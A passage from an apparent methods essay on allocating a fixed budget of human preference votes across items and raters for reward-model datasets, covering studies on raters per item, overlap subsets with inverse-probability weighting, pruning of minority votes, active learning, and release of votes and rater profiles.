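*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to questions with a fixed set of answers. It tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 votes and up to 500 raters per item. Two of its scores show the contrast most clearly. *Accuracy* is the share of items where the model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. *Total variation* adds up the gaps between the model's share and the raters' share for each possible answer.

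The table shows the smallest budget at which the difference between the models was statistically significant, and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget. The last column is the total-variation budget divided by the corresponding number of raters per item.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation | Items left for total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 votes, 1 rater | 1,000 votes, 120 raters | 8 |
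| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 votes, 1 rater | 500 votes, 80 raters | 6 |
| D3CODE (offensiveness) | 2,500 votes, 2 raters | 1,000 votes, 140 raters | 7 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 votes, 1 rater | 250 votes, 40 raters | 6 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 votes, 100 raters | 250 votes, 240 raters | 1 |

One or two raters were best for accuracy on four of the five datasets. The fifth had 12 possible answers and no clear favourite, so identifying the most common one probably took many votes. For total variation, the best number of raters ranged from 40 to 240.

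Pandita and colleagues conclude that adding raters is often more useful than adding items, and that 1,000 votes or fewer can be enough to account for disagreement, but this is too optimistic as advice for building a dataset. In the last column, the best designs for total variation had between one and eight items. A few items reveal the problem in the simulation because model B answers every item with the same proportion of noise. A real reward model might predict opinion well on end-of-life questions and badly on abortion, and a test with seven items could easily miss that.

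The advantage of using more raters also doesn't grow steadily. In one comparison, the researchers divided 2,500 votes on simulated toxic comments in different ways. By total variation, model A beat model B in 86% of simulated studies with one rater per item, 77% with ten, and 87% with 250. By accuracy, the figure fell from 86% with one rater to 56% with 25. The paper gives conflicting noise levels for this comparison, so the pattern is more useful than the exact percentages. It suggests that moving from one rater to ten could make a project's result less reliable.

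The recommended number of raters per item also depended on the statistical method. For the same total-variation score, the narrowest confidence intervals came from one to eight raters per item on all five datasets. The researchers did not test their recommendations on newly collected data, which they say would have cost too much.

### Keeping track of who rated what

The simulations so far draw new raters for every item. In practice, one person usually judges many items, and an unusually strict person will be strict on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by resampling real ratings instead of sampling from fitted distributions. Its main dataset was a version of DICES in which 123 people each judged all 350 conversations.

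The researchers resampled the data in two ways. One drew ratings separately for each conversation and ignored who gave them. The other drew a group of people and used their ratings on every conversation. They scored models by the average gap between the model's and the raters' shares of each answer, which is closely related to total variation. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, the best split was 25 conversations with 40 raters each under the first method and 10 conversations with 100 raters each under the second.

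The exact best number of raters per item is uncertain. The study tried no more than 100, so the best number could be higher. When the researchers made the two models more alike, it rose only from 80 to 100. For accuracy on DICES, it was 40 with either method, but one in the 2025 simulations. These differences suggest that the best number depends heavily on how researchers model ratings.

The increase is probably due as much to the number of people in the study as to the number of votes on each item. When everyone judges every conversation, a study with 40 raters per item has only 40 people, and the only way to include more is to raise K. A project that assigns different people to different pairs can include more people without raising K.

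In the truth-telling example, suppose raters differ in how often they favour telling, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If 200 people share the 12,000 single votes equally and at random, the margin grows from 0.9 points to about 1.6. With only 20 people, it grows to about 4.5. Recruiting more people would therefore improve the estimate far more than changing the number of votes per pair.

Pandita and colleagues found a similar effect in the toxic-comments data, where the same people had judged all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, but one rater per comment was still best. For the average gap in shares, the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20. Only five people had judged each original comment, so simulations with 9 or 20 raters had to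 reuse some of them. The researchers accept that this is a poor substitute for collecting more ratings.

### Training a reward model on a fixed budget

None of these studies divided a fixed number of human preference votes in different ways and trained a reward model on each division. Dorner and Hardt cite reward modelling as an important yes-or-no task, but their theorem is about comparing finished models. Chen and colleagues trained models, but not on preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained their majority-label and every-vote reward models on the same pairs, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would have been better to collect the extra votes on new pairs.

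The evidence supports one vote per pair as a reasonable default for training a model to predict the majority's choice. That evidence is weaker for predicting how people split, because the model then has to learn the share of people who prefer each option from votes on similar pairs.

A project that collects several votes per pair must also decide whether to combine them into a majority label before training. Dorner and Hardt cite research from 2022 and 2023 in which keeping the votes separate worked better when raters often disagreed or when the model's assumptions were correct. Majority labels can be more robust when the assumptions are wrong. A Bradley-Terry model's assumptions can fail on moral comparisons with three or more responses to a prompt, so neither option is clearly better for such comparisons.

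Researchers could test much of this with MultiPref's existing votes. They could set aside 2,000 pairs for testing, then train one reward model on 8,000 other pairs with one vote each and another on 2,000 of those pairs with all four votes. Scoring both models on how often they predict the winner and on the squared difference between predicted and observed vote splits would show whether the best way to divide the votes depends on the goal. Testing this on moral comparisons would require a similar dataset with many more moral prompts.

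## Planning a collection that mixes single votes with repeated ones

A project can collect one vote on most pairs, which covers more questions for the same number of votes, and extra votes on an overlap subset to measure disagreement. How it chooses the subset determines whether the disagreement found there can be generalized to the other pairs. Community Alignment uses this design, but its shared prompts avoid the most contested subjects, so disagreement on them is a poor estimate of disagreement in its other conversations.

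### Three ways to choose the overlap subset

Suppose a project has one vote on each of 10,000 pairs and can pay for a second rater on 1,000 of them. Suppose also that two raters would disagree on 30% of the 10,000 pairs.

The simplest choice is a random draw, which gives an unbiased disagreement rate for the whole dataset. But if 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs are moral comparisons, the sample will contain only about 100 of them, and the margin of error on their disagreement rate will be almost 10 percentage points.

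If moral comparisons matter to a project, its designers can instead select pairs for a second rating by topic, choosing 400 of the 1,000 moral pairs and 600 of the 9,000 others. This halves the margin of error for moral pairs to 4.8 points. If raters disagree on 39% of moral pairs and 29% of the rest, the sample will show 33% disagreement, compared with 30% for the whole dataset, because moral pairs make up 40% of the sample but only 10% of the dataset.

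The project can also choose adaptively which pairs get more raters, adding them where a model or the earlier votes suggest that people will disagree. Suppose a model flags 2,000 pairs as likely to divide people, and raters disagree on 42% of those and 27% of the rest. If 600 second votes go to flagged pairs and 400 to the others, raters will disagree on 36% of the sampled pairs.

Weighting corrects both biases by counting each selected pair in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. In the sample chosen by topic, a moral pair had a 400 in 1,000 chance of selection and counts as 2.5 pairs, while any other pair had a 600 in 9,000 chance and counts as 15. The 156 disagreements on moral pairs therefore represent 390 in the full dataset, and the 174 on other pairs represent 2,610. Together they make 3,000 disagreements in 10,000 pairs, or 30%.

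| Pairs that get a second rater | Unweighted disagreement rate | Weighted rate | Margin on weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 30% | 30% | ±2.8 points |
| 400 moral, 600 others | 33% | 30% | ±3.3 points |
| 600 flagged, 400 others | 36% | 30% | ±3.6 points |
| 1,000 flagged, no others | 42% | Cannot be calculated | – |

In the last row, unflagged pairs had no chance of selection, so no weighting can correct for their absence. An adaptive rule should give every pair some chance of a second vote. That chance shouldn't be tiny, because a pair selected with probability 0.01 is weighted as 100 pairs, and a few of those can change the result substantially.

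Targeting also makes the overall rate less precise, even after weighting. To estimate that rate as precisely as possible, a project would send about 220 of the 1,000 votes to flagged pairs, barely more than the 200 a random draw would give them. Extra votes on moral or flagged pairs are worthwhile only for learning about those pairs in particular.

Weighting works even if the model flags the wrong pairs, as long as the project records the selection probabilities correctly. If the model is poor, the project only wastes the effort it spent on targeting. This is a concern with reward models, since the Bradley-Terry models in *Diverging Preferences* did slightly worse than chance at identifying contested pairs.

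Another adaptive rule gives every pair two votes and adds raters only where those two differ. If raters would split 70/30 on a pair, the first two votes agree 58% of the time, and the pair then gets no more raters. As with HelpSteer2, the analyst has to leave out the later votes to get an unbiased disagreement rate.

In *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), the designer sets each item's probability of receiving each type of label before collecting any labels, subject to a limit on the expected total cost. An adaptive scheme changes these probabilities during collection. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) points out that the data used to decide where labels are needed then depend on earlier allocation choices, and that the analysis has to account for this.

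Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, tested a complete version of this approach. They wanted to estimate the average politeness and offensiveness ratings that different age groups would give to a set of texts. A language model rated everything, and they used a limited number of human ratings to correct its errors. They collected the first human ratings at random and used them to predict for which groups the model was least accurate. They then collected more of the remaining ratings from those groups, in batches, while keeping every selection probability above zero. They weighted each human rating by the inverse of its selection probability.

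For people over 50, the group the model predicted worst, the average error on politeness fell from 13.6 points with random selection to 11.2 with adaptive selection. On offensiveness it fell from 5.6 to 5.2. But the average error across all age groups rose, from 6.4 to 7.1 on politeness and from 3.9 to 6.0 on offensiveness. The exact sizes of these changes are unreliable because they come from 20 trials with very few human ratings. In the politeness test, about 12 ratings came from the over-50s, compared with 9 under random selection. The researchers say they were aiming for gains in particular groups, and a project that targets moral pairs should expect a similar trade-off.

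### A plan for 12,000 votes

This plan uses the same budget as the examples in the previous section. The project collects one vote on each of 10,000 pairs, then shows a random 1,000 of them to a second rater. It also makes a separate random draw of 1,000 pairs and, several days later, shows each one again to the rater who first judged it.

With 200 raters, each person casts 50 first votes, judges five pairs that someone else has already judged, and repeats five of their own. Spreading the extra votes this thinly limits one unusual rater's influence on either rate. The project should schedule more repeats than it needs, because some raters will not come back.

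Suppose different raters disagree on 30% of pairs and raters change their own vote on 15%.

| Votes | What they estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 first votes | Average support share | Within ±1.0 point |
| 1,000 votes from a second rater | Disagreement between raters | 30% ± 2.8 points |
| 1,000 repeats by the same rater | Rater inconsistency | 15% ± 2.2 points |
| Both sets of extra votes | Average lasting disagreement, τ | 0.30 ± 0.07 |

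τ is twice the difference between the two rates, or 2 × (0.30 − 0.15) = 0.30. If the two samples are independent, its margin of error is 2 × √(2.8² + 2.2²), or about 7 percentage points. The maximum τ at this disagreement rate is 0.60, so about half of the disagreement is lasting.

Using the same 1,000 pairs for both purposes would reduce the margin on τ to about 0.06, if the analyst compares the second rater with both of the first rater's votes. A slip in the first rater's original vote raises both disagreement rates, so part of the error cancels in the subtraction. But only half as many pairs would get any extra vote.

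The result depends heavily on how consistent raters are. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If the rate were 25% instead of 15%, τ would be 0.10 ± 0.08, and the project could conclude little more than that some lasting disagreement probably exists.

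The plan covers 2,000 fewer pairs than 12,000 single votes would, and it estimates the average support share almost as precisely. Giving every pair two raters would measure disagreement more precisely, but it would cover only 6,000 pairs and would not measure inconsistency. For most projects, the mixed plan seems the better use of the money.

If moral pairs make up a tenth of the dataset, each random sample contains about 100 of them, and the margin on τ for moral pairs is about 0.24. Assigning 400 votes in each sample to moral pairs cuts this margin to about 0.12, and the project can then weight the results to recover the overall figures.

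The other change makes it possible to tell whether disagreement is concentrated in certain pairs, which takes four votes per pair. A project can have three more raters judge each of 333 random pairs, instead of one more rater judging each of 1,000. This takes about the same number of extra votes, and the margin on the disagreement rate barely changes, at about 3 points. In the earlier example, about 45 of the 333 pairs would split two against two if every pair were equally contested, and about 75 would if the disagreement were concentrated.

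The pairs with a second rater can also be used to test the reward model, if the project keeps them out of training. When raters disagree 30% of the time, noise in single votes adds 0.15 to the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the votes. If that average is 0.20 on these pairs, the remaining 0.05 is the model's own error, so its predicted support shares are typically off by about 22 percentage points.

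### Why pruning for majority labels discards dissent

Some data platforms already vary the number of votes per item, but they do it to spend less money on getting majority labels. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) studied images from car cameras, about which workers answered questions such as whether the object in a box is a human being. In the larger of the two datasets, 94 workers gave more than a million answers, and most questions had answers from five to twelve workers. The researchers call an answer a *minority report* if it differs from the majority's or is "can't solve". Only 4.2% of answers were minority reports.

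They trained a model to predict whether the next planned answer would be in the minority, based on the worker's record and the image's. They then replayed the platform's records and cancelled the answers that the model rated as likely to be in the minority. They cancelled no answers to questions with fewer than three earlier votes or a minority share above 20%. With hourly updates, this rule cut 35% of repeated answers, which would have saved about 92 hours of work.

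The abstract reports that cutting over 35% of repeats preserved more than 99.9% of majority labels, but the results section gives the 99.9% figure for a 22% cut. For the 35% cut, it gives an F1 score of 0.997, where 1 means perfect agreement with the original labels. Very few majority labels changed in either case. The test was a simulation on old records, using questions that nearly everyone answered the same way.

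On a moral comparison, the same rule would remove the votes a designer most needs. Suppose a project plans to ask ten people about the dying-parent pair, of whom seven would advise telling and three would advise silence. If a model predicted dissent perfectly, the rule would cancel the three votes for silence. The majority label would not change, so the rule would score 100%, but the measured disagreement rate would fall from 0.47 to 0.

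Exempting questions with visible dissent from the rule helps only partly. The first three raters often agree even when the population is divided (37% of the time on a 70/30 pair), and the rule can then cancel later dissenters. The rule would also cut the hours of anyone who often disagreed with the majority. In the simulation, 9 of 87 workers lost more than half of their assignments at the 35% setting. Those workers may be careless if the questions are about pedestrians, but on moral questions they may hold minority views, and cutting their hours would slowly change the rater population.

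Weighting can't correct this, because the rule cancels votes based on predicted answers, and some dissenters' votes have no chance of being collected. Liao and colleagues found that cancelling repeats at random preserved fewer majority labels than their rule did. Random cancellation is better for measuring disagreement, though, because it leaves the estimated rate unbiased on every question with at least two remaining votes.

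Liao and colleagues accept that a dissenting answer can be valuable, but they assume that the majority label is the truth, which is sensible for labels about pedestrians. Someone building a moral dataset could use the same kind of model for the opposite purpose, to find the pairs where dissent is likely and assign more raters to them.

### Methods that look for disagreement

Choosing items this way is part of *active learning*, in which a model trained on the labels so far selects what people should label next. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) find in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that methods for collecting further labels on old items have treated disagreement as error. One of these methods, *ActiveLab* (2023), chooses in each round between getting a first label on a new item and getting another label on an old one. It is designed to produce a reliable consensus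 label, so it treats a lasting 60/40 split only as an obstacle.

Ordinary active learning often selects the items on which the model is least certain. But if a model predicts a 50/50 split on the dying-parent pair and people really are evenly divided, its uncertainty is correct and another vote will add little. According to Gruber and colleagues, Baumler and colleagues proposed in 2023 to match the model's uncertainty to the raters' instead. Under that approach, a pair deserves more votes when the model is confident and people are divided, or when the model is unsure and people agree. A project can't know how divided people are until it has several votes on at least some pairs, so it still needs to start with a small overlap subset.

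Later work also addressed how to choose raters. Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, gave their model a separate output for each rater and selected items using the differences between these outputs. On two datasets, they matched the results of training on all the labels while saving 70% of the annotation budget. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) tested several ways of choosing raters based on which items they had already labelled and what labels they had given. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) examines how a shared budget of human feedback should benefit different kinds of user. It also lists half a dozen recent methods for selecting preference comparisons and describes them as improving the use of feedback for learning.

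A method that deliberately collects unusual items can serve its purpose well and still produce a misleading disagreement rate. A project can use such a method for part of its budget if it measures the disagreement rate on a separate random subset.

Some evidence also suggests that a simple, even spread of votes works well. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of conversations labelled for emotion to test how well a few votes on an item predict the rest of the panel's. The second extra vote on an item improved the predictions only about a third as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant. The paper cautions that its findings may not apply to every annotation project, and labelling emotions is quite different from judging moral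 advice. Still, the results are a reason to compare any adaptive scheme with a random one before taking on the extra complexity.

### What to record and release

A mixed design is useful to other researchers only if they can tell which part of the design each vote came from. For every vote, the project should keep the following and publish all of it except the profiles discussed below.

| Record | What an analyst can do with it |
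|---|---|
| Each individual vote, before filtering, with its date and order | Calculate disagreement under any definition, and separate first votes from later ones |
| A stable pseudonym for each rater | Measure inconsistency and see whether the same people dissent on different pairs |
| Ties, abstentions and skipped pairs, as separate answers | Distinguish indifference from conflict |
| How the project selected the pair for extra votes, and with what probability | Weight the results |
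| The order of the responses and the version of the instructions | Check for position habits and changes in the task |
| Removed raters and votes, with reasons | Repeat the analysis without the filter |

The selection probability is easy to forget and may be impossible to reconstruct, especially if a model chose the pairs and has since been retrained.

Ties and abstentions need separate codes because counting them as dissent can change what a figure means. Liao and colleagues counted "can't solve" as a minority report. In their second dataset, 5.2% of answers were minority reports and 4.6% were "can't solve", so nearly 90% of the apparent dissent was abstention. A rater comparing two responses might also choose "tie" either because both are acceptable or because both are offensive. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that earlier work has not explained what a preference label measures when several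 responses to a prompt are acceptable. A "both acceptable" option would at least show how often that happens.

Xu and colleagues also recommend releasing individual votes and tied preferences. A project that has kept its votes can still correct an early release, as HelpSteer2 did by later releasing individual scores.

### Whether to publish rater profiles

Collecting rater profiles lets a project correct for an unrepresentative pool. Suppose half the population is religious, but only 20% of the raters are. If 80% of religious people and 60% of others favour telling the dying parent, support in the raw votes will be 64% instead of 70%. Weighting each group by its share of the population corrects this, and Xu and colleagues recommend collecting background information partly for that reason.

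Publishing the profiles is a separate decision. Xu and Jurgens warn that demographic data can invade people's privacy and misrepresent their identities, and that many of these risks begin when a project collects the data. The votes in a preference dataset add to the risk because they can reveal someone's religion or politics. In Community Alignment, 44% of the choices also come with a written explanation, which may include details of the person's life.

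Even broad categories can single people out when combined. Five countries, six age bands, two genders, five levels of education and six religious groups make 1,800 possible profiles. If 1,000 raters were each equally likely to have any of these profiles, more than half would have one that nobody else shared. Real raters cluster in common profiles, so fewer would be unique, but those who were would tend to belong to the small minorities that exposure could harm most.

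By comparison, detailed profiles seem to offer outside researchers only a modest benefit. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which models trained with demographic data seemed to rely more on signals from individual raters than on patterns shared by a group. Giving each rater a stable pseudonym preserves those individual signals without a profile.

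A reasonable compromise is to publish votes under random pseudonyms not linked to the raters' accounts elsewhere, along with results already weighted to the population. The project can also publish one or two broad traits if every combination of traits covers many people, and offer fuller profiles only to researchers who agree to conditions on their use. Pseudonyms still carry some risk, because someone who knows how a colleague voted on a few unusual pairs could find the rest of that person's votes. Raters should therefore know before they start that their individual choices will be public.
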